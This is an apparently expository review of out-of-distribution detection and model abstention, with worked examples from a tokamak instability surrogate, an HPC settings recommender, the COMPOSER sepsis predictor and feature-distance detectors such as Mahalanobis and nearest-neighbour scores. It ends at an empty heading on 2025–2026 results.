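A climate model calculates its conventional physics anyway, so it can always fall back on those results. In a fusion device, the accurate method can take far too long to serve as a fallback. A tokamak holds hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, and a tall, narrow plasma is prone to drift up or down into the wall. At a growth rate of 100 per second, an uncontrolled displacement grows 2.7-fold every 10 milliseconds.

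The detailed solver MEQ-FGE-L takes about three minutes to calculate the vertical instability growth rate for one plasma state. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, trained a neural network to reproduce its results in 35 milliseconds on one processor core. Their data combined 10,162 plasma states from experiments on Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, with 8,734 simulated scenarios for SPARC, a newer machine with a more elongated plasma.

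The average error on held-out cases was 5.4 per second for C-Mod and 12.7 per second for SPARC. Both errors were calculated against the solver's output, so they measure how well the network copies the solver, not how well it would predict a real SPARC plasma.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained five copies of the network from different random seeds and took the standard deviation of their predictions. This spread had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, calculated from summary inputs such as plasma current and elongation. The two measures of unfamiliarity therefore tend to rise together, but this doesn't show that either predicts errors. The distance may also be low for a state in a gap between the two machines' data, as it was for the mild spring day between summer and winter.

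### Which machine the errors come from

Kumar and colleagues also compared the spread with actual errors. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the lowest spread and 18.3 in the quarter with the highest. They don't say which machine these test cases came from, but their other results rule out a test set drawn only from C-Mod.

The errors of the four quarters must average to the overall error. If all the cases came from C-Mod, which has an overall error of 5.4, the two middle quarters would have to average about 0.1, which contradicts the finding that the error rises with the spread. If the cases came from both machines, which have a combined overall error of 8.7, the middle quarters would average 6.7, which fits the finding. SPARC cases alone would also fit, with an average of 14.7 in the middle quarters. The quarters therefore include SPARC cases and most likely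 cover both machines.

If they do come from both machines, part of the contrast may arise because SPARC cases are harder and have a higher spread. But if the spread only distinguished the machines, every quarter would have an error between 5.4 and 12.7. The quarters' errors actually range from 3.1 to 18.3, so the spread must also be related to error within at least one machine.

The size of the growth rate could explain some of the remaining contrast. Growth rates range from 5 to 1,200 per second, and both errors and spread are likely to be larger at high growth rates. An error of 18 matters much more at a growth rate of 50 than at 1,000. Comparing errors as a percentage of the growth rate would show how much of the pattern is due to size.

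The intervals built from the spread were too narrow for the most unusual plasmas. Nominal 90% intervals covered 89.2% of C-Mod cases and 86.8% of SPARC cases, but only 81.4% of SPARC cases with very high elongation or pressure. The researchers did not hold out these extreme cases as a group, so the training data probably include some of them. Coverage could be worse for shapes absent from training.

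### From C-Mod to SPARC without SPARC data

In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues trained the network on C-Mod alone and applied it to SPARC. They used only SPARC cases whose summary inputs overlapped with C-Mod's range, and flagged a case if its spread was more than twice the average for the validation data.

| Result on the same SPARC cases | Trained on C-Mod only | Trained on both machines |
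|---|---|---|
| Average error, per second | 18.7 | 8.1 |
| Average spread, per second | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Share of cases flagged | 67% | 12% |

This is better evidence that the spread is useful than the correlation of 0.73. Because the researchers chose cases with familiar summary inputs, a distance based on those inputs would probably miss many of them. The two machines still differ in their walls, coils and magnetic fields, and the five networks disagreed far more when none had trained on SPARC. But a third of the cases received no flag, and the study does not report the error for those cases.

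Rescaling the predicted quantity can make a new machine's data more similar to the training data. Electric currents in the metal walls slow the plasma's drift, and they take about 15 milliseconds to decay in C-Mod and 8 in SPARC. Multiplying the drift's growth rate by this wall time gives a number without units. A growth rate of 200 per second in C-Mod and one of 375 in SPARC both become 3. When the network trained on both machines predicted this product instead of the growth rate, its average error for SPARC fell from 12.7 to 8.9 per second. The product does not account for wall shape or coil layout, so some differences between the machines remain.

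### When the fast fallback is worse

A controller that rejects the network's prediction needs another one within milliseconds. An older method, RZIP, takes 1.2 milliseconds but assumes that the plasma moves as a rigid body. On 847 cases its average error was 31.7 per second, compared with 5.4 for the network, and it systematically underestimated the growth rate of the most unstable plasmas. Switching to RZIP for unfamiliar cases could therefore replace a doubtful prediction with one that makes the plasma look more stable than it is.

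Kumar and colleagues propose using RZIP only for comparison. Their rule divides the spread by its average on the validation data:

- Below 1.5, the controller uses the network's prediction directly.
- From 1.5 to 2.5, it adds closer monitoring.
- At 2.5 or above, it takes conservative action or relies on an independent monitor, and runs the full solver if there is time.

The fallback in the third case is a cautious action, which does not require an accurate growth rate. The researchers call the thresholds empirical and uncertified.

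They also tested the network as an alarm for growth rates above 100 per second. It missed 2.2% of such cases on C-Mod and 5.8% on SPARC. Most of the missed cases had a high spread, but 11% of those on SPARC had a relative spread below 1.8. At these rates, the network would miss 58 of 1,000 fast-growing SPARC cases, and a check that rejects predictions with a relative spread of 1.8 or more would fail to catch about 6 of those. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the network cannot be the only safety barrier. They add that the check's usefulness depends on how many dangerous cases it catches for a given number of rejected predictions, which they have not yet measured.

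The spread also takes time to compute. Running five networks one after another on a single core would take about 175 milliseconds, longer than the 50-to-100-millisecond control cycles the researchers mention. A controller would need to run the networks in parallel or use faster hardware.

### COMPASS and its three labels

When a model rejects unfamiliar settings for a supercomputer program, the fallback can be a trial run. The program's speed and power use depend on settings such as the number of processors and threads and the power limit. *COMPASS* (Lahiry, Banday and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a model on records of past runs and uses it to search for settings predicted to meet a target, such as a shorter runtime.

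Like the search for drug molecules with high predicted activity, this search can find inputs that look good only because the model is wrong about them. COMPASS therefore gives each suggestion one of three labels. It first splits the past runs into 80% for training and 20% for validation, then follows these steps:

1. Compute the average distance from each validation run to its 20 nearest training runs.
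2. Compute the same average for the suggested settings.
3. Find the share of validation runs whose average distance is no larger. If this share is above 99%, label the suggestion "unsupported" and stop.
4. Otherwise, predict the outcome with five further models, each trained on a slightly altered version of the training data, and compute the variance of their predictions.
5. Find the share of validation runs whose variance is no larger.
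6. Label the suggestion "caution" if either share is above 95%, and "trusted" if neither is.

The two checks can catch different problems, as distance and class probability can for molecules. Because both scores are percentile ranks, the rule will raise false alarms on between 5% and 10% of familiar settings, giving them a label other than "trusted". The rate is 9.75% if the two scores are independent.

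The distance is partly arbitrary because COMPASS replaces categories with numbers. Three ways of assigning threads to processors might become 0, 1 and 2, which would put the first twice as far from the third as from the second, even if the order has no meaning.

COMPASS produces written explanations of its labels, but one published example is misleading. It describes a suggestion with a distance score of 0.91 as closer to the training data than many validation cases, although only 9% of those cases are farther away. It also reports more than 380 similar training runs. Under the default settings the maximum is 20, because a run counts as similar only if it is among the 20 nearest and closer than the 5th percentile of validation distances. Even 20 similar runs would be inconsistent with a score of 0.91, since the score would then be at most about 0.05.

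### Choosing the next runs

Lahiry and colleagues write that COMPASS identifies which settings to run next when confidence is low, but their published algorithm returns only a label, a list of similar runs and a reason. In one example, a suggestion labelled "caution" has about 14 similar runs, and COMPASS recommends collecting more data in that region. The user gets a region to explore but no rule for choosing or ranking individual runs.

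The simplest choice is to run the rejected settings, which reveals their true runtime and adds a training case there. But one run hardly changes the label. If the 20 nearest runs are all at a distance of 10, adding a run at distance 0 replaces one of them and lowers the average only to 9.5. COMPASS would need several nearby runs before it labeled the region as familiar.

### Whether the labels match the errors

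Lahiry and colleagues compared predictions with 185 measured runs and found an average error of 13.3%. For settings labelled "trusted", they report runtimes within about 7% of the predictions. They do not give the errors for "caution" and "unsupported" settings, so the results do not show how well the labels separate good predictions from bad ones. A direct test would compare the average error under each label, with enough runs for each.

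Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence. COMPASS's search favors suggestions that meet the target, stay close to a past run, obey the user's constraints and differ from one another. The researchers switched off the last three criteria in different combinations and sent ten requests of each type for a single benchmark program. The error in this table combines the difference from a real held-out run with a penalty for breaking constraints.

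| Request | Aims of the search | Error | Distance score | Disagreement score | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend settings | Target only | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 20% |
| Recommend settings | All four | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Improve a past run | Target only | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 44% |
| Improve a past run | All four | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0% |
| Predict a change | Target only | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 40% |
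| Predict a change | All four | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0% |

The better search gave a lower disagreement score for all three types of request but a higher distance score for two of them, so on average the worse suggestions looked more familiar there. With only ten requests of each type, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that disagreement between the models is the more useful signal here.

All the average scores were also below 0.95, the limit for "trusted", even when 44% of suggestions broke a constraint. Settings can be close to past runs and still be impossible. For example, on one supercomputer with four graphics processors per node, a job that requests 16 processors needs at least four nodes. A request for 16 processors on three nodes is only one node short of a valid request, so the measured distance between the two may be very small. COMPASS needs its separate constraint check to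 rule out such settings.

### Scoring the input and the prediction together

COMPASS's distance score ignores the predicted outcome. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, instead score the input x and the prediction ŷ as a pair. The score is the logarithm of the estimated density of such pairs in the training data, which splits into two parts:

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x).

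The first part is low if the input is unusual, and the second is low if the prediction is unusual for that input. In the earlier example of two neighbouring towns, demand on every training day is either 40 or 60 units, so a forecast of 50 would lower the second part.

To estimate the density, the researchers train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on pairs of inputs and true outcomes. The diffusion model defines a path from any pair to pure noise, and the density of pure noise has a known formula. The researchers calculate the pair's density from the noise density at the end of the path and the total amount the space around the pair expands or contracts along it. This training doesn't involve the model whose predictions are being scored, so the same diffusion model can score predictions from different models. In one experiment, it worked with four types of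 neural network.

To set the threshold, Raonić and colleagues score a small sample of training cases, 32 in one experiment, and flag any case that scores more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median. If the scores followed a normal distribution, this threshold would flag about 7% of familiar cases.

### Why a common pair should have a small error

The argument for the joint score starts from the model's average error on the training distribution, ε. If the average is small, large errors must be rare wherever data are common. For a chosen number α between 0 and 1, the researchers derive

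error ≤ ε^α / p(x, y),

which holds with probability at least 1 − ε^(1−α). With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 divided by the density in at least 90% of cases. They then replace the unknown true outcome y with the prediction ŷ, on the assumption that the density changes smoothly.

That probability refers to cases drawn from the training distribution, so the result guarantees nothing for OOD inputs, the ones a warning system is meant to catch. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a low density allows a large error but does not imply one. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic and support it with experiments.

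### Evidence for the joint score

These experiments compare the score directly with errors, unlike the evidence for COMPASS's labels. The researchers counted an error as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on a sample of training cases, then measured how well the score identified large errors. The AUROC was 0.94 for a simulation of waves, 0.99 for a mixture of simulated fluid flows and 0.81 for outlining brain tumours.

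The fluid flows also show why the score needs to include the model's prediction. When the researchers scored only the input, the score had no clear relation to the error. One set of flows got the highest familiarity scores of all, but the model made large errors on it because the flows were hard to predict even from familiar-looking starting states. Other scores based only on the input also failed on this task.

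In a test with real atmospheric data, a model was trained on humidity over South America from 2016 to 2021 to forecast humidity 12 hours ahead. For 2023, the joint score accepted most forecasts for South America and flagged most for Australia and Oceania and all for Africa and Asia, where the errors were largest. The AUROC was 0.99. Much of that performance may come from telling the continents apart, which is easier than finding the worst forecasts within one continent.

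Using both the input and the prediction matters more than choosing density as the score. The researchers adapted four other diffusion-based scores to the same input-prediction pairs, and some did slightly better than density on the waves and on humidity. Density had the highest average AUROC over five tasks, at 0.945, compared with 0.927 for the next best score.

The joint score still doesn't detect a change in the relationship between input and output. If households have bought air conditioners since the training data was collected, the model still forecasts the old demand for a hot day. That pairing is common in the training data, so the score is high even though the forecast is wrong.

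Raonić and colleagues used about 64 new cases with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts the joint score into an expected error. If the relationship between score and error had changed, some of these cases would have large errors despite high scores, and the curve would fit them visibly poorly.

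## Medical predictions that come back as indeterminate

When a hospital's model makes no prediction, the patient still needs care, so a doctor or nurse usually takes over. Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's response to infection. It is a difficult case for prediction models because early treatment matters, but frequent false alarms lead staff to distrust the models. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, present COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 4 to 48 hours. If the patient's data appear unlike its training data, COMPOSER labels that hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

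The researchers trained the model on patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. They tested it on other patients there and on patients from Emory University Hospital. The six patient groups included 515,720 people in total.

### How COMPOSER checks a patient

Hospitals differ in how often they take measurements, and a network can learn these habits instead of the signs of disease. COMPOSER therefore shrinks each reading towards the average as it gets older, at a rate it learns for each variable. At the starting rate, a new reading keeps its full value, a day-old reading keeps 54% of it and a three-day-old reading keeps 9%. An encoder then compresses the readings into 40 numbers, and COMPOSER compares these with stored cases:

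1. Keep two reference sets from the training data, one of septic cases and one of non-septic cases.
2. Compute the new case's cosine similarity to every case in one set, and add up the results. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Compute the same total for each stored case.
4. Find the share of stored cases whose total is no higher than the new case's.
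5. Repeat this with the other set. If either share is above 5%, calculate a risk score. If neither is, label the case indeterminate.

Suppose the septic and non-septic sets each have 1,000 cases. If a new case is at least as typical as 80 of the septic cases and 20 of the non-septic ones, its shares are 8% and 2%, and it gets a risk score. If its shares are 3% and 2%, it is indeterminate.

Cosine similarity ignores how large the values are. The lists (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, so a case whose encoded values are ten times those of a familiar patient gets the same score as that patient. Adding up the similarities also amounts to measuring the angle between the new case and the average direction of the set, so the check, like Mahalanobis distance, treats each set as a single cluster.

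This can lead COMPOSER to return indeterminate for patients who are well represented in its training data. Suppose 4% of the cases in each reference set come from a group of patients who closely resemble one another but are the least similar to everyone else. A new member of that group can be more typical than other members, but not more typical than the remaining 96%. Both shares are therefore at most 4%, so the case is indeterminate, although a check based on nearest-neighbour distance would accept it.

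### Indeterminate cases and false alarms

COMPOSER labelled about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours indeterminate:

| Setting | Non-septic hours labelled indeterminate | Septic hours labelled indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

If new cases came from the same distribution as the reference cases, the check would label only about 5% of them indeterminate. The actual rates are much higher because the reference sets are not a random sample of the training data. The researchers selected cases by how many values were missing and how wrong the network's prediction was, using the cutoffs that gave the best results. An indeterminate label can therefore mean that a patient has too many missing readings or resembles patients whose outcomes the network predicts poorly.

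The ranges in the table cover both hospital systems, including held-out patients from the one that supplied the training data. In intensive care, the rate for non-septic hours differs by at most 3.2 percentage points between groups, so most of the indeterminate labels don't come from the move to a new hospital.

At Emory, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, 85.5% fewer than the 0.296 raised by a plain neural network. In a unit with 20 beds, that means just under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency department, COMPOSER's rate was 77.9% lower, at 0.038 compared with 0.172.

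Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction in false alarms to the indeterminate label, but this comparison can't isolate the label's effect because COMPOSER also has the encoder and the adjustment for old readings, which the plain network lacks. Refusing about a quarter of non-septic hours at random would remove only about a quarter of false alarms. Running COMPOSER with and without its check would test the label's effect directly.

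The size of the reduction is also uncertain, because the plain network's published precision and false-alarm rate can't come from the same count of alarms. Its precision in intensive care at Emory was 23.0%, almost the same as COMPOSER's 24.3%. Over about 1.88 million patient-hours, its false-alarm rate of 0.296 means about 558,000 false alarms. A precision of 23.0% would then require about 167,000 true alarms, but only about 57,000 of those hours were septic.

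In the median group, COMPOSER refused every septic hour for only 1.1% of septic patients. It raised at least one alarm for more than 90% of septic patients in every group.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examines the introduction of COMPOSER at two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's risk score passed a threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert. The study compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

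| Outcome | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | Observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Recommended fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |

The expected values come from a statistical model that accounts for trends, the season, Covid infections and how ill the patients were. The main result, a reduction in mortality of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), is the difference between the expected 11.4% and the observed 9.5%. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points between the two periods, and with so few patients in the second, that drop could easily be chance. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible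 because the five months included a winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, but the earlier data covered less than two full years.

The improvement in care is easier to link to the alerts than the fall in mortality is. For just over half of the alerts, nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Compliance with recommended care rose in both departments, but mortality fell significantly in only one.

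The study measures the effect of the whole alert system, including the risk score, the indeterminate label, the alert, staff training and regular feedback. Every patient after the launch had the same system, so no group had COMPOSER without its check. Boussina and colleagues don't report how often it returned "indeterminate" or measure effects on patients without sepsis, who should benefit most from fewer false alarms. To isolate the effect of abstention, a trial could randomly assign patients to COMPOSER with the check on or off and record which patients in both groups the check would label indeterminate.

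Patients with an indeterminate prediction have no risk score, so they trigger no alert. The study describes no separate message for them, so a nurse may not be able to tell them from patients with a low risk. Shashikumar and colleagues had already written that it was unclear how staff should treat the two groups differently. They suggested sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that staff might order new laboratory tests for a patient with many missing readings. They also suggested monitoring the weekly rate of indeterminate cases and retraining the network if the rate changes. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on medical language models, where studies of abstention do not distinguish between possible next steps.

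*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system that keeps COMPOSER's check, which withholds predictions for unfamiliar patients. When a patient passes the check but has a risk score in an uncertain range, a language model also assesses the patient for 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. The deployment adds to the evidence that hospitals can run such a check, but it doesn't independently replicate the mortality result.

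### Refusing patients from another region

Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem*, tested abstention more directly, by measuring models' accuracy as they withheld predictions for more and more people. They used health checks from Hirosaki, in northern Japan, to predict who would develop diabetes, abnormal blood fats or high blood pressure within a year. They then applied the models to people in Wakayama, who were on average ten years older.

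The most successful detector was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each person's 334 recorded items into 75 numbers and then reconstructs the items from those numbers. The unfamiliarity score is the sum of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed items. Because the network was trained only on records from Hirosaki, it should reconstruct unfamiliar records poorly. Each disease model used only 20 of the 334 items, so an unusual value in an item the model didn't use could still cause a refusal.

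For diabetes, declining to predict for 31.1% of people raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, roughly the level in Hirosaki. For abnormal blood fats, declining to predict for 34% raised it from 0.70 to 0.76. The detector made almost no difference for high blood pressure, where accuracy had hardly fallen. An ensemble of networks improved the predictions for high blood pressure but not for diabetes.

The diabetes result depends on very few people. Only 312 of the Wakayama records had a known outcome for diabetes, and only 12 of those were from people who developed it. AUROC here is the average share of healthy people ranked below each person who develops diabetes, so each of the 12 counts for a twelfth. Suppose the model ranks ten of them above 90% of the healthy people, and the other two above only 30%. AUROC is then (10 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3)/12 = 0.80. Refusing to make predictions for those two raises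 it to 0.90, even if nothing else changes.

Among the people who developed diabetes, those the detector refused had lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months and the model's most important variable. They looked healthier than the others, so the model was likely to rank their risk too low. Withholding their predictions avoids false reassurance, but only if someone then examines them in another way.

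Tosaki and colleagues also took the refusal rates from the point where accuracy peaked in the Wakayama data. A clinic would have to choose its threshold before knowing the outcomes, so it should expect a smaller improvement.

### Patients who look ordinary

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) compared 24 detectors on two public collections of intensive care records, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180 patients). For each test, they trained the detectors on one group of patients and measured how well each recognised patients from another group. The table shows the best result any detector achieved.

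| Training patients | Patients to detect | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 |
| First admitted to a cardiac unit (MIMIC-IV) | First admitted to other units | 0.80 |
| Caucasian (eICU) | Other ethnic groups | 0.61 |
| Over 70 (MIMIC-IV) | 70 or younger | 0.57 |
| Over 70 (eICU) | 70 or younger | 0.52 |

Detectors recognised patients from the other collection almost perfectly, but they could barely distinguish younger patients from older ones. The first result may partly reflect differences in record-keeping, because the inputs included the number of times staff measured each variable. COMPOSER's adjustment for old readings is meant to limit the influence of such differences.

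Younger patients are hard to detect because their heart rates and blood tests overlap heavily with those of older patients. A hospital that knows its training data contain only people over 70 can check a new patient's age. Missing this shift may be harmless, but the benchmark doesn't report whether predictions of death were worse for the groups that detectors missed.

The detectors also performed poorly on some obvious errors. When the researchers multiplied a single variable by 10, as a mistake in units might, the best AUROC was 0.84 on eICU and 0.78 on MIMIC-IV. Scores based on class probability could do much worse than guessing. For a simple neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, using low certainty to flag eICU patients as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of only 0.13, because the network's predictions were usually more certain for those patients than for familiar ones.

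### Who bears the cost of abstention

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 patients, and half of those errors are on the 100 most unfamiliar patients. If the model gives no prediction for those 100, the accuracy of its remaining predictions rises from 90% to 94.4%. But it would have been right about 50 of the 100, so the hospital makes fewer errors overall only if doctors are right about more than 50 of them.

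Now suppose 800 of the patients belong to a group that is well represented in the training data and 200 to one that is not. If the model made a prediction for every patient, it would misclassify 60 in the first group and 40 in the second. Instead, it returns "indeterminate" for 40 patients in the first group, including 20 it would have misclassified, and for 60 in the second, including 30 it would have misclassified.

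| Group | Refused | Accuracy before | Accuracy on the rest | Overall, if doctors get 70% of refused cases right | Overall, if doctors get 40% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well represented | 5% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 92% |
| Under-represented | 30% | 80% | 92.9% | 86% | 77% |
| All patients | 10% | 90% | 94.4% | 92% | 89% |

Among patients who still get a prediction, the accuracy gap between the groups shrinks from 12.5 points to 1.9, which makes the model look much fairer. But patients from the under-represented group are six times as likely to get no prediction, so how well doctors handle the refused cases affects that group most, for better or worse. An evaluation therefore needs to report each group's refusal rate and what happened to the refused patients.

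There is little measured evidence on whether refusal rates differ between demographic groups. Shashikumar and colleagues report separate rates for septic and non-septic patients, but not by age, sex or race. The closest evidence is the benchmark's best AUROC for ethnicity, 0.61. At that AUROC, if scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that refused 5% of Caucasian patients would refuse about 11% of the others. This rough estimate applies to groups that were entirely absent from the training data. Some detectors had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the absent groups as more familiar than the groups they were trained on.

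*LCMS-Net* describes a model that uses chemical measurements to help determine causes of death. The model abstained on about 27% of cases, mostly deaths from heart disease or pneumonia. It abstains when its two most likely answers have similar probabilities, so these cases were ambiguous but not necessarily unlike its training data.

Refusals also take up staff time, and further refusals tend to catch fewer errors. *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* reports an accuracy of 97.27% when the model refuses its least certain 16% of slides and 99.48% when it refuses 50%. Without refusals, accuracy is about 93.5%. For 1,000 slides, the first 160 refusals therefore remove about 42 errors, and the next 340 remove about 20. Pathologists would have to read those 340 slides even though the model classified about 94% of them correctly.

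An indeterminate prediction poses less risk to patients when they then receive the care they would have received anyway. *Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs* describes models that gave no prediction for many people, and recommends that these people still attend screening. This reduces the savings from using the models, but nobody loses access to an eye examination.

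### When doctors know that the model has abstained

Researchers who estimate the benefit of abstention usually assume that doctors treat a case the model declines to predict as they would without a model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none.

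Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned clinicians to see all of a model's predictions, or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. They used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and also withheld a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. The table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or withheld.

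| Result | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians may also have focused on the other conditions because the model still showed its predictions for those.

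Experience with AI may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. The experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the cause.

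## Distance inside neural networks

COMPOSER compares the 40 numbers that its encoder computes from patients' raw readings, rather than the readings themselves. Similarly, detectors for images and text usually measure distance between features, which are the numbers that a network's internal layers compute from an input.

### Why features replace pixels and words

A striped row of four pixels might have brightness 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which differs from the original by 1 in every pixel, a straight-line distance of 2. A plain grey row with brightness 0.5 differs from the original by 0.5 in every pixel, a distance of 1. By this measure, the grey row is closer to the original than the shifted stripes are.

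Comparing words has a similar weakness. "The film was superb" shares three of its four words with "the film was dreadful" and none with "a brilliant movie".

A classifier has to ignore such differences to assign the right class. Its last internal layer typically holds several hundred features. The output layer turns these into one score per class and then into class probabilities. Training shapes the features so that images of the same class get similar values. The distance between two images' features is therefore a supervised measure of similarity, like random-forest proximity, but it also reflects how far apart the feature values are.

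The class probabilities can mislead because they can be very high for an input far from every training case, such as the molecule with 50 rings. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave this as a reason to measure distance in the features instead.

### Distance to the nearest class

Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features f(x) to the nearest class centre:

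U(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is a single covariance matrix for the spread of images' feature vectors around their own class averages. The method needs no retraining, so anyone with a trained classifier and its training data can use it.

Lee and colleagues justify the formula by noting that if each class's features followed a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities would have the form that a classifier's output layer produces. Features with other distributions can also produce that form, so it doesn't show that the features are normal. In later tests, the features were often far from normal.

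In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was given photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the highest class probability detected 32% of the house numbers, and ODIN, an earlier method based on adjusted class probabilities, detected 87%. Mahalanobis distance in the last layer detected 55%. Altering each image slightly before scoring it and combining distances from several layers raised this to 96%. Much of the method's early success therefore came from these two additions, which many later versions leave out.

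### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption of normal distributions. They scale each feature vector to length 1, z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and use the distance to the k-th nearest training image:

U(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Sun and colleagues used the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour (k = 50) for CIFAR-10, so a single stray training image cannot make nearby inputs look familiar. They scaled the feature vectors to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so ranking neighbours by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity. The scaling matters because they found that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on a standard classifier's unscaled features.

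The miss rate, which papers call FPR95, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Over five OOD collections, the average miss rate was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five, but its average was worse because it missed 68% and 84% of the images in the other two. On house numbers, it missed 9% and nearest neighbours missed 28%, so someone who tested only on that collection would have chosen Mahalanobis distance.

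### Subtracting what all classes share

Researchers distinguish far OOD inputs, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles, from near OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined why Mahalanobis distance often fails on near OOD inputs. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, the features of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images differed clearly in the 120 directions where the features varied most. The features were similar in the remaining directions, but those directions still added a large amount to every distance, which obscured the difference.

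Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole:

RMD_c(x) = MD_c(x) − MD₀(x).

MD_c is the squared distance to class c, and MD₀ is the squared distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all classes together. The score is the smallest RMD_c.

Suppose a network has two features. The first separates two equally common classes, centred at −10 and +10, and the second is centred at 0 for both. Within each class, both features have a variance of 1. Over all the data, the first has a variance of 101 and the second still has a variance of 1.

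| Features of the new image | Distance to the nearest class | Distance to all the data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) | 9 | 9.99 | −0.99 |
| (7, 0) | 9 | 0.49 | 8.51 |
| (10, 100) | 10,000 | 10,000.99 | −0.99 |

The first image is typical of its class except in the second feature, which does not help separate the classes. The second image lies at an unusual point between the classes. Plain distance gives both the same score, while relative distance flags only the second. But relative distance also rates the image in the third row as familiar, because the absurd value in its second feature cancels out completely. outPro can miss a failing sensor in much the same way.

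Relative distance raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.53 to 0.69 on a test with bacterial DNA sequences. The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned a large pre-trained network on the familiar classes. For one such network, plain distance reached 0.944 on the CIFAR test and relative distance reached 0.931. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found the same pattern in newer image networks, with the largest gains for those that had not been fine-tuned.

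### Results from 2025 and 2026

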